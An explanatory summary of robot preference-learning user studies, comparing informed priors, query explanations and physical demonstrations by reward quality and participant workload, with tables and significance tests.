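The user study tested the informed prior and the explanations separately. Each of the 12 participants used both the original belief and the informed prior, each with and without explanations. They watched pairs of simulated motions of an arm carrying coffee and answered ten queries about each of two tasks, one with the laptop neglected and the other with the person neglected. The robot updated its belief after every answer and used the updated belief to choose the next query.

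The informed prior and the explanations both led to significantly better rewards after ten queries (p < 0.001 for each), and combining them worked best. Each alone gave about the same improvement (p = 0.976 for the difference).

Explanations helped people's robots even without the informed prior, which is surprising because in simulation, explanations without that prior eventually did worse than no explanation. One possible reason is that real people don't ignore every other feature when asked to focus on one. The study also stopped at ten queries, so it may have missed a later decline.

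The study didn't test the whole method, because participants gave no demonstrations. A program generated the demonstrations that neglected the laptop or the person, and the researchers gave the robot the correct division of features. They also assigned participants a preference and repeated it before each of the four combinations. In a kitchen, the robot would have to work out which feature one person's demonstrations neglected, and it could get this wrong. Neither this study nor the one with the real arm shows how often the robot would make that mistake.

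The next table shows how participants experienced the four combinations. Workload runs from 0 to 100, and a rank of 1 means most preferred.

| Starting belief | Explanation | Workload | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| Informed | No | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Original | Yes | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| Informed | Yes | 17.2 | 2.08 |

Explanations reduced workload (p = 0.002), made the queries easier to answer (p = 0.002), and made their purpose easier to understand (p = 0.026). The informed prior improved the learned reward without affecting workload.

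Participants ranked explanations higher on average, but the differences weren't significant (p = 0.231). They also didn't feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn (p = 0.113). Some found it helpful to know what the robot was unsure about, but one didn't know how much priority to give the named feature, and another liked balancing the features without guidance. The last two raised a concern similar to the problem in the simulations, where focusing on one feature left the robot without information about trade-offs.

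### Less physical work than demonstrating

The second paper also compares the effort of answering queries with the effort of guiding the arm. Participants in both user studies filled out the same NASA workload questionnaire, so the researchers could compare the 12 people who answered queries with an explanation to a separate group of 12 who gave demonstrations after the robot named a feature.

| | Preference queries | Demonstrations | p-value |
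|---|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 | 0.002 |
| Overall workload | 17.4 | 24.2 | 0.205 |
| Workload without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 | 0.658 |

Physical demand was much lower with preference queries, as we would expect when people press a button instead of moving an arm. Overall workload didn't differ significantly, but the comparison used two small groups of different people and could have missed a real difference. It is therefore weak evidence that the mental effort is the same.

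The participants also did different amounts of teaching. In one study, they rated their workload after answering 20 queries, and in the other, after giving six demonstrations, plus three for practice. A demonstration took about 17 seconds, but the paper doesn't report how long the queries took. It also doesn't compare the resulting rewards, so it's unclear which method would teach the robot more in the same time.
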